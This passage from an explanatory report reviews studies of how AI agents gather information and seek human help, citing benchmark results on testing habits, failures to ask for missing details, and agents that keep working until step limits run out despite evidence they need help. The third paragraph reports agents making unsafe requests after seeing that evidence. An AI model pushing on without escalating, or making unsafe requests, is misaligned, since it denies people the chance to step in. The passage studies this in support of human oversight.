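In a second task, the model had to write code to read a file in an unknown format. It always ran a test before trying its code, even when tests were relatively expensive, and further training on the task didn't change this. The same habit can look careful or wasteful depending on the price of a test, so we can't infer much about an agent's attitude to risk from how often it tests unless we vary both the price and the stakes.

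Training can help an agent learn when to stop gathering information. In one example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an untrained model inspected all 14 options at a total cost of 134, then chose one worth 93.29, for a net loss of 40.71. After training, it chose the same option after eight inspections costing 27, for a net gain of 66.29. In another example, the untrained model committed too early and could no longer afford the best item. These are individual runs chosen as illustrations, but they show that the same model can buy too much information in one task and too little in another.

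Agents also often fail to ask people for information they need. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Four leading models from early 2026 completed 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the details, but 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61%. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved almost as many as Claude, but nearly two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. The success rates are a harsh measure of judgment, because missing a single detail was enough to fail a task.

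Agents sometimes fail to act on information they already have. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repairs that they couldn't finish without outside help. In 98.6% of these runs, the agent gathered enough evidence to tell that it needed help, but in 33.5% it kept working until it had used all 80 of its allowed steps. Giving agents an explicit way to hand the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also reduced the share in which the agent made unsafe requests after seeing the evidence from 3.9% to 0.7%. These agents didn't need to gather more information, because they already had enough to justify stopping. One model rarely used the new option, though, so making it easier to ask for help won't be enough for every agent.
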